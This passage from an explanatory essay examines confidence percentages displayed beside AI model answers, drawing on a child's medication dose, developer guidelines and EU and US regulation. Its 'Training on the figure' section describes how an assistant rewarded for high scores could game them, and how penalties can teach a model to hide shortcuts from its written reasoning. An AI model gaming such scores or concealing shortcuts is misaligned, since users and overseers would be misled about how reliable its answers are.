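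Testing calibration within smaller groups helps. Computer scientists call a score multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. But even a multicalibrated score describes groups of answers, while the dose shown for one child is either right or wrong. "80%" is the share of correct answers in the set the developer chose for comparison, and a different set, such as all answers about that drug, might give 70%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have no generally accepted solution.

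Surgeons and weather forecasters face the same problem, and few people call them dishonest for quoting percentages. But a surgeon who knew that patients like this one did much worse than average would be dishonest to quote the average. The same standard seems right for developers. A company that has found the 44% should not show 80% on questions about rare diseases, and one that has never tested such questions should tell the user so.

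False precision is easier to fix. If pharmacists mark 200 answers with similar scores and find 120 right, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. "About 6 in 10" is a fair summary of that, while "61%" suggests that the developer knows more than it does. A label could read:

"About 6 in 10 answers with this score were right when pharmacists checked 200 of them in November 2026. The score comes from a separate automatic check. We have not tested it on rare diseases."

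From this label, the parent can learn what the number measures and where it may fail, without the assistant making any claim about what it thinks. But the label is long and many people will read only the number, so the display should probably show "about 6 in 10 were right when checked" and put the rest one tap away. If a low score appears beside a confident instruction, the label can't resolve the conflict, so the assistant would still need to change its wording.

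### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's guidelines come close to the argument for disclosure. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the model should communicate uncertainty whenever that uncertainty would, or should, influence what the user does, and be more explicit when an error could have serious consequences. The Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer, so a wrong answer is worse than no answer even when hedged. In one example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name of the medicine rather than reply that it looks like ibuprofen.

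That version also tells the model to express doubt in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This default applies to the model's own words, so it doesn't prevent a company from displaying a separate score.

OpenAI announced a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another of the five values, human agency, includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Both seem to favour telling the parent about the doubt. The revision also drops most of the detailed style guidance, possibly including the default against percentages, which is close to a style rule. Otherwise the change may be modest, since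 Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Model Integrity and Character*, an essay about such documents, quotes the constitution's standards of honesty: Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and should try to have "calibrated uncertainty" based on evidence and sound reasoning. According to the constitution, honesty matters more for an AI than for a person because, as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them about themselves and about the world. Mowshowitz quotes this reasoning at length in *The Claude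 Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

Both documents cover the model's conduct, not the interface around it. If the assistant has reason to doubt the dose, an unqualified "300 mg" conflicts with OpenAI's 2025 guideline and fits badly with Anthropic's standard, whatever confidence score the software shows beside it. If only the software has access to the score, the assistant may be following its guidelines while the product as a whole confuses users.

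The developer could solve this by giving the assistant the score before it writes its final answer. The assistant could then treat the score as evidence, as it would a web page, and either qualify the dose or explain why it disagrees with the score. With a common myth, for example, it could explain that the low score probably reflects how often people repeat the mistake. This would fit both companies' guidelines better than an unqualified answer with a number attached.

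### Training on the figure

A separate score is a useful check partly because nobody has trained the assistant to raise it. That could change quickly if users prefer answers with high scores and the developer starts rewarding the assistant for them. Suppose that before this training, 50 of 100 answers score 90%, and 45 of those are right. The other 50 score 50%, and 25 of those are right. After the training, all 100 answers score 90%, but still only 70 are right.

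The display is now 20 points too confident. The developer could correct this by relabelling every answer "70%", but the display would not distinguish the two groups. The AUROC would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.50, no better than chance.

The assistant can raise the score even if the base model never changes. If the score is an average of token probabilities, adding predictable words will raise it. If it is the share of the base model's samples that agree with the assistant, the assistant can learn to give the base model's most frequent answer, even when that answer is a common mistake. The cases where the two disagree, which are where a second figure is most useful, would then disappear. This can happen without an intention to deceive, because training makes whatever earns a high reward more common.

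Penalties can backfire in a similar way. If a developer penalises a model for shortcuts it mentions in its written reasoning, the model may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

Rewarding accurate confidence is much safer than rewarding high confidence. A proper scoring rule, such as the one in RLCR, gives the assistant no reason to exaggerate. This improves the assistant's own estimate but doesn't provide an independent check on its answer. If the assistant has learned the wrong rule for a drug, the mistake can affect both the dose it states and its confidence in that dose.

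A developer can also reward high scores without meaning to. If raters see the figure when they judge answers, and the developer trains on their ratings, a preference for high figures will enter the training. The same can happen if managers choose between two versions of the assistant by their average displayed confidence. To keep the check independent, the developer would have to hide the figure from raters and judge new versions by whether their figures are accurate. Later base models may also learn from web pages that assistants helped to write, and become more confident in the assistants' repeated mistakes. Testing the models on new questions with known answers would help reveal either problem.

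### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires disclosure about a system as a whole rather than about each answer. Under Articles 13 and 15, the provider of a high-risk system must state the system's level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. These descriptions would disclose the 44% accuracy on rare diseases better than a percentage beside each answer does. Where applicable, the provider must also explain how to interpret the output, which would presumably include any confidence figure.

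These duties would seldom help the parent directly. The instructions are for deployers, which excludes people using a system for personal purposes. A general assistant is also usually not a high-risk system. That category includes many AI-based medical devices, systems for triaging emergency patients, and systems that help courts research and interpret the law, but usually not a lawyer's own research tool. For chatbots in general, Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but not to tell them how often it is wrong. Under the Act's original timetable, many of the high-risk duties would apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

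US rules on clinical software put more weight on reasons than on accuracy figures. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exclusion. One condition, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations. "60%" gives a doctor no basis to review. The rule of 15 mg per kilogram, with a link to its source, comes much closer to providing one, and a percentage could accompany the rule but not replace it.

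That condition applies to software used by professionals. The FDA adds that its existing digital health policies still apply to software that counts as a device, including software intended for patients or caregivers. Whether an assistant that answers a parent's question counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The guidance sets out the agency's thinking and is not itself law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, even though the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. A company deciding how to label a language model's probability is likely to find little help in the guidance.
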